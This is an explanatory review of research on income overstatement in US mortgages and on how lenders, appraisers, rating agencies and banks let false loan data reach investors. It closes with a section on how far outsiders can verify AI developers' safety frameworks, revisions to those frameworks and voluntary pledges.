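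They offer three explanations. Until 2007 few borrowers of any kind were delinquent, so the bank had little evidence that low-documentation loans were worse. It also charged the same rates whether or not a loan came through a broker, to comply with fair-lending rules. And it sold more than 85% of its loans to investors, which reduced its own losses from bad ones.

For someone whose payslips would have led to a refusal, $46 a month was a cheap way to get the loan.

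### Employees who could have proved their income

Jiang and colleagues' decomposition shows that low-documentation borrowers were worse risks than they looked, but not whether the loans attracted such people or tempted ordinary borrowers to lie. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida (2015), in *Credit Rationing, Income Exaggeration, and Adverse Selection in the Mortgage Market*, came closer to separating these explanations by comparing employees with the self-employed. Their data covered 458,872 loans New Century Financial made through brokers between 1998 and 2005. New Century was one of the largest subprime lenders, meaning it lent mainly to people with weak credit records.

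Low-documentation loans were meant for the self-employed, but 30% of New Century's borrowers who were employees had one, as did 79% of its self-employed borrowers. Employees can normally prove their income with a tax form from their employer and two recent payslips, so these borrowers paid a higher interest rate to avoid sending in papers they probably already had.

Ambrose and colleagues describe the borrower's decision with a small model. The borrower first decides how large a loan they want and then works backwards to the income that would qualify for it. For an employee, the stated income is x times the true income, where

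x = μ² / (4r²βy).

In this formula, μ measures how much the borrower wants to borrow, r is the extra interest on a low-documentation loan, y is the borrower's true income, and β is the amount the lender will lend per dollar of stated income. Exaggeration is greatest among people who want large loans and have low incomes. Doubling r cuts the exaggeration, x, to a quarter.

For employees, the model's formula for exaggeration does not include the chance of being caught. An employee whose false income is found in an audit can still get a full-documentation loan next time, so the model assumes they lose little. A self-employed borrower depends on low-documentation loans and would find it harder to borrow again after being caught. The model therefore adds a factor for the self-employed that reduces exaggeration as audits become more likely, penalties grow, or the borrower expects to need another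 loan.

New Century's price list for July 2006 gives an idea of what borrowers stood to lose by paying late. A borrower with a good record could borrow 85% of a home's value at 8.2% on a stated income. After one payment sixty days late, a borrower could get a loan of that size only by documenting their income.

The repayment records fit the model. Among self-employed borrowers with similar recorded details, those with low-documentation loans were 0.53 percentage points more likely to fall sixty days behind within two years. Among employees, the difference was 1.24 percentage points. About 5% of all borrowers fell that far behind, so the difference was roughly a tenth of the overall rate for the self-employed and a quarter for employees.

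New Century had also recorded many borrowers' job titles, which allowed a more direct test of exaggeration. Teachers with low-documentation loans reported $1,458 a month (24%) more than teachers who had proved their income. Letter carriers reported $103,128 a year without proof and $60,252 with it. Ambrose and colleagues compared 313 job titles among employees and found that average income was higher in 90% of them when nobody had checked it. The average difference was 28%, but it was slightly below zero across 55 job titles among the self-employed.

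Some of the employees' extra reported income may have been real, since teachers, for example, earn more in some cities than in others. After allowing for place, age, credit score and other characteristics, Ambrose and colleagues estimated that employees exaggerated their incomes by about 13%. A formula like the one Jiang and colleagues used gave an estimate of about 8%.

Adverse selection, in which riskier borrowers choose low-documentation loans, is easy to confuse with lying. An employee with secret debts might choose such a loan to avoid scrutiny and still report their true salary. A builder might choose one for ordinary reasons, then overstate their income by 20% on finding that nobody checks. If missing paperwork were enough to make people lie, the self-employed should have exaggerated about as much as employees. They apparently did not, and their loans were only slightly riskier. Most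 of the extra risk came from employees, whose decision to go without documents was itself a bad sign. Many of the borrowers brought in by adverse selection then exaggerated their income.

The separation is incomplete because Ambrose and colleagues cannot tell how many employees chose the loan in order to lie and how many overstated their income later, perhaps because a broker suggested it. To find out, a lender would have had to check the incomes of randomly selected borrowers after they had chosen their loans. The result for the self-employed is also less certain than it looks, because the minority who could document their income may have been unusually high earners, which would hide exaggeration by the rest. New Century's payment records end in early 2007, so they miss the collapse in house prices, but they show that employees' low-documentation loans were riskier before it.

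New Century seems to have known about the problem. It charged about 53 basis points extra for any low-documentation loan and another 15 if the borrower was an employee. It was also more likely to reject employees who applied without documents than those who applied with them, while the opposite was true for the self-employed. In Ambrose and colleagues' model, a lender tolerates some exaggeration because a premium high enough to stop it would also drive away borrowers who exaggerate only a little and are still profitable.

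### Exaggeration and the housing crash

Exaggeration could have been common without causing much of the crash, and economists disagree about how important it was. Mian and Sufi (2017), in *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications During the Credit Expansion*, compared income growth on mortgage applications with income growth on tax returns in the same 3,014 zip codes (US postal areas). Between 2002 and 2005, incomes on applications grew on average two percentage points a year faster, a gap they attribute mostly to fraud.

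Mian and Sufi give several reasons to doubt that incomes on mortgage applications rose because richer people were buying homes in poor neighbourhoods. In a national census survey, the real incomes of recent buyers with mortgages fell by more than 0.5% a year between 2000 and 2005, while incomes on applications rose by 3.7% a year. The gap was larger in zip codes where many people had low credit scores, and where low-documentation lending had grown most. Those places later had weak wage growth and many defaults, although an influx of richer residents should have helped them. Mian and Sufi conclude that lenders had extended credit to people whose prospects were not improving, and that false incomes disguised this.

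They were replying to Adelino, Schoar and Severino (2016), *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis*, whose findings had circulated since 2015. Adelino and colleagues argue that the crisis was not mainly about poor borrowers. Middle- and high-income borrowers made up a much larger share of delinquencies than in earlier years, and buyers and lenders had expected house prices to keep rising. Among home loans made in 2003, borrowers with credit scores of 660 or more accounted for 30% of the money in default within three years. For loans made in 2006, the share was 61%.

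In a 2015 response to an early draft by Mian and Sufi, Adelino and colleagues accept that borrowers misreported incomes but deny that this affects their own results. Home buyers have long earned about twice as much as the average resident of their area, so a gap between the two does not prove fraud. In two poor Chicago zip codes, buyers in 2002 already reported more than three times the average local income. The zip codes where overstatement could have been largest received only about 7% of mortgage lending. When Adelino and colleagues dropped the most suspicious areas, up to 40% of their sample, they still found that mortgage sizes had grown most where incomes had grown most.

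Mian and Sufi object that this last result depends on how one counts loans. If a buyer takes a first mortgage of $100,000 and a second of $20,000 on the same house, Adelino and colleagues record two mortgages with an average size of $60,000, although the buyer has borrowed $120,000. Second mortgages became especially common where incomes grew slowly. When Mian and Sufi add first and second mortgages together, borrowing per home grew faster in those places than elsewhere.

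The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Both accept that false incomes were a real problem, and Mian and Sufi also say that lending to weak borrowers cannot by itself explain the rise in household debt, most of which came from existing homeowners. The correction for second mortgages concerns who received credit and doesn't explain why defaults rose among people with good credit scores. Lying by poor borrowers can't explain that rise either, but people with good scores could lie too, and many of the low-documentation borrowers in Jiang and colleagues' data had good scores.

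Blackburn and Vermilyea (2010), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Misstated Incomes on Mortgage Loan Applications*, directly tested the link between misstated income and delinquency. They took the incomes that 10,171 recent buyers reported to a government housing survey, where exaggeration would have gained the buyers nothing. They compared each buyer's income with the average income on applications for similar loans in the same city at about the same time. The incomes from the two sources were close until late 2004. In 2005 and 2006, incomes on the applications were higher by about $15,000 to $17,000 a year, or almost 20%. They found no clear overstatement on government-insured loans, for which borrowers had to document their income.

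Blackburn and Vermilyea then compared delinquency across 113 metropolitan areas. The delinquency rate in 2009 was about 25% higher in the half with more overstatement than in the other half. But these areas also had higher unemployment and larger falls in house prices, and the difference disappeared once Blackburn and Vermilyea controlled for both.

Blackburn and Vermilyea raise two possibilities that weaken this result as evidence against an effect. First, the survey had only a few buyers in many areas, so the estimates of overstatement were rough and may have hidden a real effect. Second, exaggeration may also have helped cause the falls in house prices. If false incomes let people bid prices up to unsustainable levels, a comparison that holds house prices constant leaves out part of the harm. Ambrose and colleagues found a pattern that fits the second possibility. Where the share of low-documentation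 loans in 2004 and 2005 was ten points higher, house prices grew about 1.9% less over the next two years. They do not claim that the loans caused this.

Falling house prices and loose lending terms also contributed to defaults. Adelino and colleagues cite *The Rise in Mortgage Defaults* (2009), by Mayer, Pence and Sherlund, among the papers that stress falling house prices. Blackburn and Vermilyea cite it for evidence that lenders had relaxed their standards and that defaults rose especially fast on loans with little or no documentation.

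These causes worked together. Suppose a borrower owes $285,000 on a $300,000 house and can't keep up the payments. If house prices have risen by 10%, the borrower can sell for $330,000 and repay the loan. If prices have fallen by 20%, a sale brings in $240,000 and leaves $45,000 unpaid. Exaggerated incomes put more people in houses they could not afford, small down payments left them with little equity, and falling prices meant they could no longer repay their loans by selling. This also helps to explain why the loans looked sound for so long, since rising prices had kept many struggling borrowers from defaulting.

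### How firm the evidence is

The evidence that borrowers overstated their incomes is strong, because researchers who used different lenders and different yardsticks all found it.

| Study | Yardstick for true income | Borrowers | Estimated overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Proven incomes of similar borrowers | Low-documentation borrowers at one bank, without the self-employed | 28.7% on average, 20.0% at the median |
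| Ambrose and colleagues | Proven incomes of similar borrowers in the same job | Employees with low-documentation loans at one subprime lender | About 13% |
| Blackburn and Vermilyea | Answers to a housing survey | Home buyers in US cities, 2005 and 2006 | Almost 20% |
| Mian and Sufi | Tax returns from the same zip code | Home buyers in 3,014 zip codes, 2002 to 2005 | Two points a year of extra income growth |

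The size of the exaggeration is less certain. Blackburn and Vermilyea's average includes many borrowers who had to prove their income, so exaggeration among those who did not was probably well above 20%, higher than the estimates from either lender's records. None of the four studies could show who made up the false figures, and some borrowers may not have known what their broker wrote on the form.

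The evidence for adverse selection comes from only two lenders, both of which relied heavily on brokers, but it is persuasive because the extra risk was concentrated among employees, who had the least need to avoid documents. Nobody has measured how risky those employees would have been if they had all told the truth, so exactly how much of the extra risk came from selection and how much from lying is unknown.

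The link between lying and the crisis is the least certain. Individual borrowers who seemed to exaggerate more were more likely to fall behind on their loans. Across cities, however, the connection disappears after accounting for unemployment and house prices, and researchers cannot yet tell whether exaggeration contributed to the large rise and fall in prices.

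## How lenders and investors let false mortgage data through

A borrower's lie could cost an investor money only if several companies along the way accepted it. Lenders sold most of their riskier mortgages for securitisation, in which a bank pools thousands of loans and sells investors the right to the payments. US mortgage pools without a government guarantee grew from $1 trillion in 2003 to $2.7 trillion in 2007, according to *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2020), a review of research on fraud in the crisis. Griffin has a stake in the subject, having consulted on such cases for the US Justice Department and private parties, and owns a company that has taken part in lawsuits against banks.

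### One loan's path to an investor

Suppose a buyer with no savings wants a $300,000 house. The buyer earns $4,500 a month, but the income on the form is $6,000. The buyer also promises to live in the house but plans to rent it out. The lender lends $240,000 on a first mortgage and $60,000 on a second, then sells the first mortgage and describes it as the only debt on the house. When an investor buys a share of a pool of mortgages that includes this one, the data contain three false statements from different people.

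| Party | What it could know | How it earned money | What it lost if the data were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Often the true income, and who wrote the figure on the form | A commission on each completed loan | Little, apart from its standing with the lender |
| Appraiser | The state of the house and the agreed price | A fee for each valuation a lender ordered | Little; a low valuation put future work at greater risk |
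| Lender | Everything in the loan file, including any second loan it made | Fees, and the price a bank paid for the loan | Money on loans it kept or had to take back |
| Underwriting bank, which assembled and sold the pool | The files it reviewed, and its own estimates of house values | The gap between what it paid for the loans and what investors paid | Money on securities it still held, and later legal settlements |
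| Rating agency | The loan data the bank supplied | Fees from the bank | Reputation, and later legal settlements |
| Investor | The rating, the prospectus and data on the loans | Interest | The payments that borrowers failed to make |

The underwriting bank divided each pool into slices. The lowest slice absorbed the first losses, so the top one could be safe even if many borrowers defaulted. Banks also bundled lower slices into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations, and had the agencies rate those. About 85% of all these securities initially received the top rating, AAA. For corporate bonds, that rating implied about a 1 in 1,000 chance of default over five years.

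In principle, this created many chances to catch a false statement. But Griffin points out that the underwriting bank paid every other firm in the chain, directly or indirectly, and made more money from a bad loan it could sell as a good one.

### Lenders that asked fewer questions

A lender that expects to keep a loan has reason to ask about things the form leaves out, such as how secure the borrower's job is. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008), a draft of an article published in 2010, tested whether lenders asked less when they expected to sell the loan.

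Researchers used a quirk in how investors treated credit scores. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had made a score of 620 a guideline, and private investors followed it. A loan to a borrower with a score of 621 was therefore easier to sell than a loan to one with 619, although the borrowers were almost equally risky. If lenders screened both equally carefully, the borrower with 621 should have been very slightly less likely to default.

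Keys and colleagues studied more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Investors' pools held more than twice as many low-documentation loans to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to borrowers just below. The loans just above 620 were also more likely to default within two years, by about one percentage point, or a fifth of the average default rate of 5%. Loan terms and borrowers' recorded characteristics did not change abruptly at 620, so the researchers concluded that lenders had done less to check borrowers whose loans they expected to sell.

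For full-documentation loans, the cutoff was 600. Twice as many loans from just above the cutoff reached the pools as from just below it, but they did not default noticeably more often. Keys and colleagues suggest that the documents already contained much of what a lender would have learned by asking.

Other economists have questioned whether the design shows anything about the effects of selling loans. Lenders may have used 620 as a cutoff, investigating applicants below it more closely, because investigating costs money and is worthwhile only when the risk is high. They would then have turned down more applicants below 620, and those they accepted would have defaulted less than borrowers just above it, even if no lender sold loans. Pools would contain more loans from just above 620 because lenders had made more of them. Keys and colleagues could not compare the share of loans sold on each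 side of 620, because their data covered only loans that lenders had sold.

Some evidence suggests that selling loans to investors contributed to the jump in defaults at a credit score of 620. New Jersey and Georgia passed laws against predatory lending in 2002 and 2003 that drastically reduced securitisation, then repealed them. The jump soon returned after the repeal. If it had come only from lenders' own rule of thumb, it should not have depended on sales, although the laws may also have changed which loans lenders wanted to make.

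Later studies included loans that banks had kept. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, again found that securitisation affected lenders' decisions on subprime low-documentation loans. Griffin notes their finding that borrowers just above the cutoffs were distinctly worse on characteristics that investors never saw, such as self-employment. A lender following a rule for its own protection would have had little reason to relax its screening on those characteristics in particular.

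*Securitization and Loan Performance* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) studied the same bank as *Liar's Loan?* and confirmed the jump in delinquency at a credit score of 620. But the loans the bank sold did better than the loans it kept. Several months often passed between making a loan and selling it, so buyers could see whether the borrower had started paying and whether local house prices were falling, and they took the better loans. Some buyers could also return a loan that became delinquent within about 90 to 120 days. The bank had checked too little because it hoped to sell the loans, and it was left with many of the worst ones.

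Together, the studies make it likely that lenders checked less when they expected someone else to bear the loss. The measured effect is modest, about one more default per hundred loans. This estimate would not include any decline in standards that affected loans on both sides of the cutoff.

### Second loans that investors never heard about

The lender in the example already knew about the second loan because it had made that loan itself. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, looked for such cases by matching the loan data investors received with the same borrowers' files at Equifax, a credit bureau. They searched for mortgages that sellers had reported as the only debt on a house even though the borrower had taken out a second loan at the same time.

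More than 7% of the loans reported as having no second loan did have one, or 13.6% on a broader definition. The data on these loans understated total debt by an average of about 20% of the house's value. If a buyer owed $300,000 on a $300,000 house, for example, the investor would see a debt of $240,000 and assume the buyer had $60,000 of their own money at stake. If prices then fell by 10%, the investor would think the buyer still had $30,000 to protect, but the buyer would owe $30,000 more than the house was worth. Piskorski and colleagues found that the misreported loans were about 10 percentage points, or about 70%, more likely to default than similar loans with no second loan.

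They then examined the internal records of a large subprime lender. In almost all cases of misreporting, the lender's records included the second loan, so the information had been lost or altered after the borrower supplied it. Public deed registries confirmed the pattern for other lenders. Nearly all the hidden second loans came from the same bank as the first.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta criticised a 2013 draft of this research in two commentaries. In one, it pointed out that investors' data listed a second loan missing from the credit bureau's files just as often as the reverse. The Atlanta Fed (2013) therefore considered public property records, which deed registries file at about the time of the sale, a better source. This is a good reason to doubt the exact rate of misreporting. But if the mismatches had been mostly clerical errors, the affected loans should not have defaulted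 so much more often than others.

The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) argued that deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions. Piskorski and colleagues found that pools with more misreported loans did not sell at a discount. Investors may not have known about the false data, or may have known and not cared. Griffin favours the first explanation. Even investors who looked only at the rating relied on the loan data indirectly, because the rating agencies put figures such as total debt into their models.

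False promises to live in the house seem to have started with borrowers. Griffin and Maturana's *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?* (2016) and a separate study by Piskorski and colleagues both found such promises in about 7% of loans. The rate did not vary systematically from lender to lender, and it probably would have if some lenders had encouraged the practice.

### False data in fully documented loans

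Griffin and Maturana looked for three signs of misreporting: a hidden second loan, a false claim about who would live in the house, and an inflated valuation. About 48% of loans had at least one, and those loans were 51% more likely to become delinquent. Misreporting was similarly common in low- and full-documentation loans.

Payslips and tax returns prove the borrower's income, but not the value of the house or whether the borrower will move in. A lender that collects them can still leave its own second loan out of the data it sends to the buyer of the mortgage. The data for a full-documentation loan could therefore show the correct income but understate the borrower's total debt.

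Lender staff also forged some of the documents. *Liar's Loans, Mortgage Fraud, and the Great Recession* (Herndon, 2017), a working paper from the Political Economy Research Institute, retells an account of a branch of the lender Ameriquest where staff called the break room the "Art Room". They cut the name from one person's tax form and glued it onto a form that showed a higher income. With a low-documentation loan, they didn't need to do this. A former Ameriquest loan officer said that when borrowers felt uneasy about signing a false statement of income, processing staff sometimes filled in the income later.

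Griffin and Maturana's 48% depends heavily on valuations. Hidden second loans affected about 10% of loans and false occupancy claims about 7%, so more than 30 of the 48 percentage points must be loans whose only sign of misreporting was the valuation. Griffin and Maturana compared valuations with a computer model's estimates, which can also be wrong about a particular house. Their evidence on second loans is firmer because whether a second loan exists is a matter of fact. The same lender had made both loans in two-thirds of those cases, a smaller share than Piskorski and colleagues found.

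The lenders with the most hidden second loans had much higher default rates than their recorded data and known misreporting could explain. These lenders had probably been careless or dishonest about other facts too.

### Checks by people who needed the sale

Appraisers and rating agencies did check, unlike the lender that asked too few questions, but their income depended on deals going ahead.

An appraiser who valued the example house at $280,000 could have stopped the sale, because the lender had planned to lend $300,000. Professional guidance allowed appraisers to consider the agreed price but not to aim for it. Griffin reviews research that found that 45% of valuations matched the agreed price exactly, and that appraisers who valued homes below that price got less repeat business. More than 11,000 appraisers signed a petition against pressure from lenders.

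Even if every appraiser were honest, random mistakes could make the valuations on completed loans too high on average, because low valuations stop loans. The economists Demiroglu and James argue that this explains the inflated valuations. Griffin replies that random errors do not produce enough inflation in realistic simulations, and that New Century's records show very few loans rejected because of a low valuation. The inflation was also greatest where a slightly higher valuation would bring a loan down to a round limit, such as 80% of the house's value, which suggests that many appraisers were aiming for the valuation the loan needed.

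Banks paid rating agencies to rate their securities, and could take their business to a more generous agency. Griffin describes how analysts at Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest agencies, raised ratings above what their own models supported. Without these adjustments, the AAA slices of collateralised debt obligations would have been rated only BBB, several grades lower. When one agency's model gave a slice AA and its rival's gave AAA, the first agency often raised its rating to match. S&P held back a stricter model because it feared losing business. Moody's chief executive told the board in October 2007 that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality".

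Even a fully independent rating agency would have given many wrong ratings, because the loan data it received were false. The agencies themselves made the ratings even less accurate.

### Faults that banks found and passed on

The underwriting banks had better information than the agencies. They ran their own models of house values and paid outside firms to check samples of loans against the lenders' rules. Many banks later admitted in settlements with the Justice Department that they had pooled loans that reviewers had already found defective. They had also ignored models that showed inflated valuations.

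Griffin argues that banks used the reviews to bargain with lenders for lower prices. Suppose a reviewer finds the hidden second loan in the example. The bank tells the lender, which agrees to take $5,000 less for the mortgage. The bank then sells the mortgage to investors as a loan with no second debt. The discounts also did little to discourage the lenders that misreported most, which gained market share until 2006.

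The banks' heavy losses are hard to explain if they knew about the fraud. They had kept large amounts of mortgage securities, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that their chief executives lost an average of $30 million each on their own bank's shares. Another study found that securitisation employees bought homes much as other finance workers did, which suggests that they did not expect a crash. Griffin answers that most of those employees were too junior to know how widespread the fraud was. Griffin also argues that several banks were betting against the lower slices of mortgage securities while holding AAA slices that they meant to sell in time. But Griffin accepts that economists disagree about whether top bankers saw the crisis coming.

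The two views can both be true, because a banker could know that a borrower's file was false and still expect rising house prices to cover the debt.

A lender's losses also did not always reach its executives. Herndon, following the fraud researcher William Black, argues that executives at many lenders collected bonuses on the early fees and kept them when the company failed. On this view, making lenders keep a share of their loans would not have been enough, since many failed lenders had kept plenty of theirs.

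### What the false data cost

Herndon estimates that foreclosures on loans in these pools cost $500 billion between 2007 and 2012, with low-documentation loans accounting for about $345 billion. Most of that loss cannot simply be attributed to fraud, because some honest borrowers would also have lost their homes in the crash.

To separate the two, Herndon compared low-documentation loans with full-documentation loans in the same zip code that had similar credit scores, loan sizes and other recorded features. The difference in losses is the "excess", the amount beyond what investors could have expected from the data they received. The loans came from pools with Wells Fargo as trustee, which made up a little under 40% of the market in 2007, and Herndon scaled the results up to the whole market.

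Full-documentation loans are a poor baseline if many of them are fraudulent too, so Herndon excluded those made by 25 institutions accused in two lawsuits of widespread fraud. Low-documentation loans lost about $66,000 more per foreclosure than the remaining full-documentation loans, out of an average loss of $176,000. Across the market, the extra losses came to about $125 billion, or a quarter of all foreclosure losses. Without the exclusion, the estimate was $83 billion.

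For the higher estimate, Herndon removed those institutions' full-documentation loans but kept their low-documentation ones. That estimate therefore compares low-documentation loans from all lenders with full-documentation loans from only the better ones, so some of the difference may reflect bad lending in general. The lower estimate includes fraud among the full-documentation loans, which makes the excess look smaller.

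Both figures include honest borrowers who were riskier than their files showed, as does the unexplained gap in delinquency in *Liar's Loan?*. Herndon counts these borrowers deliberately, on the grounds that sellers had told investors that only low-risk borrowers could skip the paperwork. The estimate includes losses that falling house prices made worse, but it leaves out all losses from false data in full-documentation loans.

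## How far AI developers' safety claims can be checked from outside

Researchers could estimate how often mortgage data were false because they had tax returns, credit-bureau files and property deeds to compare them with. Outsiders have few such records of an AI developer's safety work. Most research on developers' safety claims is therefore about whether anyone outside the company could detect a false claim or a broken promise, which is easier to determine than how often claims are false.

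### Four ways to mislead

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that an outside laboratory will test each new model for a month before release. The developer could mislead the public about this in four ways.

| | What the developer does | What an outsider needs to discover it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Reports a month of testing when the laboratory had a week | The test records, or the laboratory's own account |
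| Broken promise | Releases the model without any outside test | Knowledge of what the developer did, and a promise clear enough to break |
| Selective omission | Reports four tests that went well and leaves out a fifth that went badly | A full list of the tests |
| Quietly changed promise | Rewrites the framework so that a laboratory "may" test new models, without mentioning the change | The old and new versions of the framework |

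A developer can break a safety promise, make a false statement or selectively omit information without doing the other two. It might skip a promised test and openly admit it, which involves no false statement. A report can selectively omit information even if every sentence in it is true. And if a developer removes the test requirement from its framework before releasing the model, skipping the test no longer breaks a promise.

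Outsiders can tell from public documents alone that a developer has quietly changed a promise, as long as someone has kept the old version. To discover other problems with its safety claims, they usually need information that only the developer or its testers have.

### Promises too vague to break

Nobody can show that a company broke a promise unless the promise was fairly specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI, examined the commitments in frameworks that twelve companies had published after pledging to do so at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. It scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored higher for writing that it "will" do something than for writing that it "may consider" it.

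Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational because it comes from industries with decades of practice, so these scores are less damning than they look. But a company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would score 54%, so most of the twelve could have promised much more than they did.

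All twelve scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk they would accept. They typically used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. If a company promises to keep risk acceptable and then releases a model that critics consider dangerous, the critics cannot prove it broke its promise.

Some promises also depended on what competitors did. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a threat. An unchanged model that crossed the threshold in January could therefore fall below it in June if a competitor released an equally dangerous one. To check Meta's decision, an outsider would have to know what every competing model could do.

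The study covers written promises, so it can't detect false statements or omitted test results. It mentions a few broken promises in passing. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had committed to sharing test results. Six companies that had made the Seoul pledge, including Mistral, never published a framework. Anyone could spot these failures because the companies had not published what they promised. If a company had promised to test its models thoroughly and then cut the tests short, outsiders would probably not have noticed.

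A high score does not mean a company has good safety practices. A company could define a clear threshold, set it far too high and still score well, while a careful company that published little would score badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The paper was revised in March 2026 but still scores Anthropic on its May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

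### Promises rewritten without notice

Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments between versions, but they compared versions for only two companies. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, searched systematically for quietly changed promises, collecting every public version Zhu could find of the twelve companies' frameworks and whatever each company had published about its changes. Seven companies had issued more than one version. Zhu made twelve comparisons of consecutive versions, covering 710 commitments.

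In this study, a commitment is any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether it says the company "must" do it or only "may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what had to happen as a result, but not if it only changed the wording. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

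Three of the changes show how this worked.

| Company | What changed | What the company disclosed about the change | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A model with a "high" risk result could not go out; now it can if safeguards reduce the risk enough | The old rule and the new one | Announced |
| Microsoft | Staff will discuss improvements to the framework at least every twelve months instead of every six | That it was "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
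| OpenAI | A commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access shrank to an optional clause on outside evaluation | Nothing | Silent |

Zhu calculated two rates from these classifications:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

For the three changes in the table, the strict rate is two in three and the lenient rate is one in three. The real rates are similar, at 64% and 30%. They cover the eight revisions that came with some account from the company, which contained 392 material changes. Companies fully announced 140 of these changes, partly announced 134 and left out 118. The rates exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. In one of them, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside testers try to defeat its safeguards.

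Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a change as weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in another way. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%. These percentages exclude 173 new commitments. New and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumbered those that were weakened, removed or moved, so the study does not show that frameworks became weaker overall.

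On the strict count, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies were about equally likely to mention either kind of change, but they described weakenings more vaguely. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", then changed it to acceleration from "historical rates", which removed both the number and the baseline dates. The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions, so someone who read only the announcement would have been unlikely to guess that this threshold had become less precise.

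When Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, it explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Stelling and colleagues cite this as evidence that companies can be more open about revisions. Zhu agrees that Anthropic announced that change, but finds that its account did not fully identify 58 of the revision's 86 material changes. For instance, Anthropic never mentioned that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

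Companies also replaced nine files without changing the version number, and two of the replacements changed a commitment. A reader who had downloaded a framework before it was replaced would have a different document with the same name.

Zhu thinks the vaguer descriptions of changes that weaken a policy fit a pattern in which organisations publicise what they add and say less about what they loosen. Zhu does not accuse anyone of hiding changes on purpose. The staff who write a list of changes may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual sentences, but such carelessness should equally affect descriptions of changes that strengthen the policy.

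Language models did much of the classification, which is a reason for caution. A model from Anthropic's Claude family made the first pass, and Zhu reviewed the disputed and doubtful cases. Other runs and other Claude models repeated parts of the work as a check, but no other person classified the changes independently. Anthropic's own revisions accounted for 165 of the 392 changes.

The line between "partly announced" and "silent" was especially hard to draw. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. On a sample of fifty commitments, two other Claude models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. Counting changed sections instead of changed commitments lowers the strict rate to 49%. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that companies leave about half or more of their changes without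 a full account, but the share they never mention at all is uncertain.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their reasons for a revision, but this has not visibly helped so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it, although eight revisions are too few to judge the law by. Zhu wants the law to require a list of every material change.

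### Pledges kept in private

Finding out whether companies keep their promises is harder than finding out whether they change them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues, describes an attempt to check whether companies had kept an early set of pledges. The White House first obtained these eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, and sixteen companies eventually made them. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, protect model weights from theft and report what their models could do.

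Wang and colleagues divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pledges already fitted the first group's business better, though the gap looks like adverse selection, with later signers gaining the same public credit while having less to show for it. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a pledge to protect model weights made little sense for them. Other pledges were too easy to score on. Fourteen of the sixteen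 companies got full points for marking AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that generate either.

The scores also do not reliably show which promises companies broke. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights because Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence of protection. The companies had promised to protect the weights but not to publish how, and publishing too much detail could help a thief. A zero could therefore mean that a company had neglected its security or that it had good security and did not disclose it.

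High scores may instead overstate what a company has done. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published about themselves, so OpenAI's 83% means that its own documents, which nobody had checked for accuracy, supported 25 of the 30 answers. The study can show where a company has given evidence of keeping a promise, but not whether the company kept it.

### Test results without the tests

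To detect a false statement or an omission in a developer's reported test result, an outsider has to know how the developer ran the test. *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined 61 claims about the performance, safety and reliability of AI models, taken from 16 public documents by twelve developers. Chaudhury used a six-field checklist to assess whether a reader could validate each claim with only the information released alongside it. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The others usually failed because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test, or outsiders could not access the setting in which it took place.

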